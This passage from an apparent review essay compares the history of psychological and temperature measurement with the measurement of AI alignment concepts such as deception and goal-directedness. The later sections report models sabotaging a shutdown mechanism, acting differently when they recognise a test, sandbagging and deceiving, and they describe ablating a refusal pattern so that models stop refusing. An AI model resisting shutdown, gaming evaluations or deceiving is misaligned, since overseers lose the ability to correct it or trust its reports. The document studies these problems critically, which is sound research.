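Fechner's critics attacked both assumptions. He assumed that the steps were equal, but he had no independent measure of sensation to check this. The makers of early thermometers faced the same circular problem. He also assumed that all human bodies respond to stimuli in much the same way. This allowed him to use himself as the subject when he repeatedly compared weights, but it left him unable to detect differences between people.

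In the 1950s Stevens, whose definition of measurement Michell criticizes, asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another, or one weight half as heavy. Their judgements implied that just noticeable differences are not equal in sensation. He replaced Fechner's logarithmic law with a power law, in which doubling a stimulus multiplies the sensation by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. Researchers still debate how far the two laws can be reconciled.

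In *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024), Michele Luchetti still counts Fechner's work as a success, describing it as a first epistemic iteration. Fechner adopted a unit he could not justify, but this made it possible to treat sensations mathematically, and later researchers could use the resulting predictions to test and correct the unit. Fechner presented his treatise as a report on work in progress. On Luchetti's reading, a measure can be wrong and still be useful, as the first thermoscopes were.

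*Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), by Bringmann and Eronen, draws a similar lesson from the history of temperature measurement. Scientists can do good work with relatively bad measurements, and if that work explains a great deal, that is a reason to trust the measurements. Psychologists have to start testing intelligence before they have a perfect definition of it, because they need what they learn from testing to write one.

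Time alone does not make this hope reasonable, since any unsuccessful programme could be described as still at an early stage. Fechner's work was a first step because others used his results to find out where he had gone wrong. The division of memory into kinds meets this condition, and the move from Spearman's single factor to a hierarchy meets it to some extent. The thousands of measures that nobody used twice do not meet it, because nobody learned enough from them to correct them.

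Luchetti also warns against expecting the rest of psychology to repeat the success. Fechner could relate sensation to weights that anyone could put on a balance, but a person rating her own conscientiousness has no such object to compare it with. She has to interpret the question, and her interpretation may differ from another person's or from her own on another day.

### Temperature and psychological constructs compared

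Physicists could change the temperature of a bath, hold it steady and see which instruments responded. Psychologists can control what people see, hear or take as medicine, but they have no direct way to change a thought or a feeling. Eronen and Bringmann call the indirect ways *fat-handed* because they change several things at once. Asking hungry people not to eat the cookies in front of them may use up self-control, but it may also annoy them or make them less willing to try hard at the next task. If they do badly at that task, any of these could be the reason.

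Thermometers are also more independent of one another than intelligence batteries are. Mercury and gas thermometers rely on the expansion of different substances, and later instruments used electrical resistance or radiation, so they were unlikely to all share the same error. The intelligence batteries that agree so well all consist of short problems solved under supervision. Psychologists do have very different instruments for self-control, but the tasks and questionnaires hardly agree.

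A theory connects temperature to heat, work and the pressure of gases, so an error in measuring temperature will show up elsewhere, for example as an engine that seems to do more work than the theory allows. Psychology also has many theories. One handbook that Eronen and Bringmann mention lists 83 about how people change their behaviour. But most psychological theories are too vague to predict what score a person should get, so a faulty measure can go unnoticed, and researchers tend to forget theories without refuting them.

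Physicists rely on relations that hold everywhere under the same conditions. Uher's example is Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance in the same way in any country and any century. People, however, change as they grow up, go to school and learn what tests are like. Mercury thermometers also lacked invariance, because their readings depended on the glass, but Regnault could measure the error by comparing them with an air thermometer. When an intelligence test works differently in two generations, psychologists can show that some of its subtests are biased, but they have no equivalent of the air thermometer for identifying which ones.

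## What the history implies for measuring alignment in AI systems

People who develop or regulate AI systems want to know whether a system deceives its users, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or resists being switched off. Deception and goal-directedness are *alignment concepts*, which people use to describe whether a system behaves as intended. Researchers have published many tests of these concepts without agreeing on how to define them. One hope is that researchers can start with a rough test of deception, compare its results with how AI systems later behave, correct the test and repeat, and that this process would make the concept more precise without separate work on its definition.

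This kind of iteration helped psychologists distinguish several types of memory, so the history of psychology is not an argument against it. But the history does give reason to doubt that iteration is enough, because neither intelligence testers nor psychiatrists came to agree on what they were measuring.

Some researchers defend this hope with qualifications. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends a six-stage procedure in which researchers state their aim, validate a test, run an experiment, and then rename or refine any construct that fails. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call their classification of deception "operational, not philosophical" and expect its categories to change as the field matures. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more doubtful. They criticise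 research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate). They think that researchers can fix small datasets and unreliable scoring with enough effort, but that unclear concepts require new theory from outside the field.

None of them claims that better tests alone will settle what the concepts mean. But researchers who keep publishing tests and put off defining the concepts are assuming this, whether or not they would defend it.

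### A general factor of alignment

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a close parallel to the positive manifold of mental tests. They tested 24 language models on 904 simulated conversations covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, accepting correction and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one scenario, a user who claims experience at a startup accelerator presents a business plan with unsound finances, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism despite the claimed expertise. Claude Opus 4.5, itself one of the 24 models, scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

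Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3 per cent of them were positive. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, explained 60.2 per cent of the variance, and the second explained only 7.8 per cent. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to *g* and conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct.

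They support this conclusion with several statistics, including a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.978. But these figures largely restate the average correlation. If k behaviours all correlate at r, then

share of first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, the first component explains 55 per cent of the variance, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives an alpha of 0.98. The comparison with random data is more informative. With random scores for 24 models, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14 per cent, so the pattern is not due to chance. As with *g*, it could have several causes.

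| Explanation | Why the scores would correlate | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition | One property of the model affects all the behaviours | Changing it shifts each behaviour in proportion to its loading |
| Overlapping processes | Many scenarios need the same skill, such as noticing that a user wants something harmful | Improving the skill helps only in scenarios that need it |
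| Shared training | Companies that train hard for one good behaviour also train for the others | The correlations weaken among models with similar training |
| The judge's habits | The judge's overall impression of a model affects every score | The correlations weaken when different judges score different behaviours |

Shared training is hard to rule out as an explanation for the correlations. The 24 models came from only nine companies. Anthropic's three models all ranked in the top four, and Mistral's three ranked in the bottom three. A company that spends heavily on safety training presumably works on honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation at the same time. These behaviours would then correlate across companies even if each behaviour needed its own training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, and they also acknowledge that their sample has fewer models than behaviours.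 If models from the same company are very similar, the number of independent cases may be closer to nine than to 24.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a similar effect in questionnaires. Training a model to be agreeable can push nearly all its answers towards the socially desirable end of the scale, so that they show a single general factor where people's answers show several separate traits.

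The judge is a further concern because every behaviour is measured the same way, by one model scoring a simulated conversation. Campbell and Fiske's design for separating traits from methods needs at least two methods. Petrova and Burden compared the judge with human raters on 50 scenarios and found that their scores correlated at 0.84. They also found little sign that Claude, as the judge, favoured Claude models. But the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for their scores. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 on which good behaviours had occurred and 0.11 on which bad ones had. The judge may therefore be good at detecting whether a conversation went badly but much worse at identifying which of the 37 behaviours was at fault.

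Agreement between judges would not show that a test measures alignment either. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) points out that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input, and mentions airline-booking tests in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. Caban also surveyed a hand-picked sample of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, of which 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

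The general alignment score also correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability among the 19 models with both scores. Petrova and Burden infer that capability explains about 52 per cent of the variance in alignment. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 78 per cent. The unexplained variance also includes measurement error, so not all of it can be counted as alignment independent of capability. The correlation may arise because more capable models understand difficult conversations better and so handle them better, or because the companies with the most money do more training for both capability and alignment.

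Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, and at −0.11, with 24 models, the loading is too small to show a relationship in either direction. Petrova and Burden read it as a sign that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high score on their scale means good conduct, so unless they reversed the scale for this behaviour, a negative loading would mean that models with better conduct overall were slightly *more* inclined to preserve themselves.

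Retraining could directly test whether there is a general disposition. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.96 and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) has a loading of 0.23, so retraining that strengthens the disposition should improve the deception score about four times as much as the sandbagging score. The test would need harder sandbagging scenarios, because nearly every model already scored close to the maximum on the current ones, which alone would lower the loading.

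### Human tests and human abilities

Researchers could avoid inventing new tests if psychologists' questionnaires were also valid for language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with what the models did when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

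Rewording the questions changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 150 American adults. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed the models' answers a great deal. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The questionnaires correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, and valuing fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. Seventeen models are too few to draw firm conclusions from these figures, but psychologists would normally count them as evidence of convergent validity. The scores still failed to predict behaviour. Models that gave less sexist or racist answers tended to show more of the corresponding bias in the practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters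 for women emphasised their warmth and generosity, and such praise can count against women in hiring.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers the model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one practical task for each construct, and gendered wording in letters is a narrow sign of sexism, so results from a different task might have matched the questionnaire more closely. Still, the study is a clear example of measures that agree with each other without measuring what their names suggest.

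Even if a model answers consistently, it may not have the attribute. On the causal account of validity, a score can measure anxiety only if anxiety exists in whatever takes the test. Lin notes that human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established either in a language model. The review recommends developing *computational analogues*, constructs that keep the theoretical role of the human original without assuming the same mechanism. An analogue of anxiety might be a state that makes a model choose safer options after a warning. Researchers could look for such a state without deciding whether the model feels anything.

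*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) borrows human constructs on a larger scale. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to list ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. An explicit definition and a shared checklist would help researchers converge on common practice. The checklist also shows where a system is weak. The paper found that the models of that time had a lot of knowledge but could hardly store new long-term memories.

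That combination is also a reason for caution, because psychologists derived the ten abilities from correlations among people, who rarely know so much while being unable to remember anything new. Abilities may be organised differently in AI systems. Petrova and Burden cite one study of 29 language models that found three factors, and another of 591 models that found a general factor explaining 66 per cent of the variance. The equal weights given to the ten abilities do not come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. A system with full marks on seven abilities and zero on the other three would score 70 per cent, but whether it was 70 per cent of the way to general intelligence would depend on what the missing abilities were needed for.

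### One name for different tests

Tests of alignment concepts already show signs of the jingle fallacy. Petrova and Burden mention two well-known tests relevant to honesty. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, rise strongly with general capability. Scores on MASK, which tests whether models contradict what they otherwise report as true, do not. A company could therefore raise its "honesty" score on TruthfulQA by training a more knowledgeable model. Psychologists would want separate names for knowing more facts and not lying, because they are different attributes.

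Deception tests also cover the concept unevenly. Shi and colleagues sorted 50 of them by how a model might mislead. All 50 test whether the model makes things up, but only nine test whether it leaves out something important, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. A model could do well on nearly all of these tests and still routinely describe a drug's benefits accurately while leaving out its side effects. Omissions are harder to test because somebody first has to decide what the model should have said.

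The same false statement can also have different causes. Suppose a model tells a user that a food supplement has strong evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned in training that people reward agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues reserve the term *strategic deception* for the last case and call the other two behavioural. A test that only compares the statement with the facts can't distinguish these causes.

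Similar doubts affect research on whether models resist being shut down. In one experiment, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though they had been instructed to allow it. Gupta and colleagues recount that a later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The behaviour was real and could matter in practice, but calling it self-preservation suggested a cause that the experiment had not tested.

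Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. For each property a study examined, three raters judged whether the study measured the right thing (construct validity), covered all of it (content validity) and would generalise to real use (external validity). The table shows how many of the 25 study-property pairs received each grade.

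| | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that the phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the grades do not show what newer systems can do.

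The review had its own measurement problem. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, the six assessments gave conflicting results, and the overall result depended on how strictly the raters scored. This may be partly because researchers tested different things. As Gupta and colleagues point out, one test had models carry out tasks on a computer, while another mostly asked them questions. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that validating their grading rules would require an independent standard of the true plausibility, which does not exist.

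### Experiments that psychologists cannot run

Iteration could work better for AI researchers than it did for psychologists. AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times, so random error need not limit them as much as it limits a psychologist whose volunteer gets tired. One study that Gupta and colleagues praise used more than 10,000 trials to detect rare behaviour. Researchers can also give identical copies of a model different incentives. If a model falsely recommends a supplement only when its instructions reward keeping users engaged, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

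Such comparisons need careful design. In many of the deception studies that Uuk and colleagues graded, the researchers had strongly steered the model towards deception or given it a goal to pursue at all costs. A model that deceives under those conditions may be playing a part or following instructions rather than deceiving for a goal it acquired in training.

Researchers can also examine and change a model's internal activity. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a pattern of activity linked to refusing harmful requests in several models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their general abilities barely changed. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause refusals rather than merely occurring alongside them. Psychologists can't manipulate intelligence nearly as directly.

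Refusal is easier to recognise than deception, however. To detect deception, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell honest text from deceptive text. The probe learns from examples labelled by people, so if their concept of deception is vague, it will be unclear what the probe detects. Gupta and colleagues tried two published probes on cases that were not deceptive, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translating a liar's words. The probes often classified these as deception, apparently because they had learned to recognise falsehood or a sinister tone.

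Even when a probe predicts a behaviour well, changing what it detects may not change the behaviour. The best pattern for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. Some methods for explaining a model's inner workings also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Retraining a model is another powerful intervention, but like experiments on people, it can change several things at once. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This *emergent misalignment* looks like evidence for a general disposition, because changing one behaviour changed others. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but odd material, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as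 misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet-related themes. Some of the original effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind.

When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers using different judges and cut-offs, the measured rate of misalignment also changed, ranging from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A difference between two studies could therefore come entirely from how they scored the answers. But researchers found this problem within about a year and can correct it by rescoring the saved answers. Psychologists seldom have such complete records of what their subjects did.

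### Moving targets

Other differences make AI systems harder to measure than people. Human intelligence scores drifted over generations, but a company can replace a model within months. Uuk and colleagues note that the systems in their review were already a generation behind the most capable ones. A test that worked on one model may work differently on its successor, so Lin recommends checking measurement invariance before comparing versions. Researchers also have to decide whether to measure a model alone or together with its instructions and software tools, which can change even when the model does not.

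A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which leading models did this. The thermometer would have been very hard to invent if water cooled whenever someone put an instrument in it. Repeating the test does not help, because the model may recognise it every time. Researchers can make tests more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use, but a model that behaves well in both may still behave badly in a rare situation that neither includes.

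Developers can also train a model on the measure, deliberately or by accident. Questionnaires and benchmark questions published online end up in training data, and a company that wants a better honesty score can train on similar questions. The score may then rise without any change in how the model behaves elsewhere. Schools teach to the test too, but a pupil can't memorise most published tests. Secret or newly written questions reduce this problem, but a company can still train for the general style of a test.

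Factor analysis is also harder to justify for AI systems than for people, because it is unclear what counts as an individual. Researchers could treat each model as one person, as Petrova and Burden do, but this leaves them with small samples of related models. They could instead ask one model to play many characters, but the results would depend on which characters they chose.

### Aligned with whom

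Researchers could solve all these technical problems and still disagree about whether a system is aligned, because calling it aligned involves a value judgement. A user may ask a company's assistant for something the company has trained it to refuse. If the assistant refuses, it is aligned with the company but not with the user. Researchers could not determine which of them matters more by making the test more accurate.

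Some desirable behaviours also conflict. Petrova and Burden observe that a useful agent has to persist when it meets obstacles, while a controllable one has to stop when told to. Most people would want both, but they might disagree about an agent that finishes saving a patient's records before it obeys an order to shut down. One expert could score this as good judgement and another as resistance to control.

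Combining behaviours into one score requires another judgement about how much each should count. Petrova and Burden's pass rate counts each scenario equally, and they wrote 239 scenarios about manipulating users but only 75 about robustness to attacks, so manipulation counts about three times as much as robustness. Fourteen of the 24 models did worst on robustness, so weighting the categories equally would lower many of their scores. A hospital worried about manipulative advice and a bank worried about hackers could reasonably want different weights.

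Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that their scenarios are in English and mostly reflect Western norms. Reporting the behaviours separately would avoid some of these disputes, as reporting mood and purpose separately does for well-being. But it would not help a regulator decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

### Four ways to improve on iteration alone

More varied measures can expose problems that similar ones miss. Jung and colleagues would not have discovered how poorly the questionnaires worked if they had only compared them with other questionnaires. Shi and colleagues similarly recommend adding versions of any test for false claims that test for omissions and misleading emphasis. But psychologists already measure self-control in very different ways, and the main result was to show that the measures disagree. Variety can reveal that a concept covers several things without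 showing which of them the concept's name should refer to.

AI researchers' clearest advantage over psychologists is in running causal tests. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to state which of three kinds of claim they are making: that a behaviour occurs, that it has harmful effects, or that a particular cause produces it. Only experiments that change the supposed cause and test other explanations can support a claim of the third kind. Following these rules would prevent many exaggerated conclusions, but an experiment can show that a pattern of activity causes false statements without showing that the pattern is an intention to deceive.

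Shi and colleagues define deception broadly as outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs. For strategic deception, they also require evidence that the system has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. This explicit definition at least lets other researchers see what evidence would count against a claim of strategic deception. Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers might define deception as systematically lowering an evaluator's accuracy, which is easier to measure, but a badly written manual would also meet this definition. Such counterexamples can help researchers correct a definition before anyone builds a test on it.

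Scientists agreed on what temperature meant only when Thomson tied it to a general theory of heat and work, and Gupta and colleagues think some alignment concepts need similar theoretical insight. For example, a theory of goal-directedness might predict how a system with a goal will act when its usual route is blocked. Researchers could then learn something from a test that failed.

Having a theory does not guarantee a sound measure either. Laplace argued for the air thermometer using a detailed theory of a fluid that does not exist. Mathematical proof does not ensure that a theory describes real systems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most of the reward functions an agent could have, the best strategy is to keep many options open, which they interpret as seeking power. The theorem is about ideal agents that maximise a reward. Whether a trained language model resembles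 such an agent is an empirical question, and answering it requires measuring goal-directedness, which was the original problem.

Waiting for a theory could also be dangerous. Governments delayed regulating tobacco and fossil fuels partly because someone could always ask for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as long as nobody presents it as evidence of intent. If a model disables the script that would shut it down, its developers have good reason to restrict what it can do, whether it was trying to survive or only to finish its task. They need to know which it was when they decide how to retrain it, because clearer instructions might work if the model was only trying to finish its task but not if it was trying to survive.
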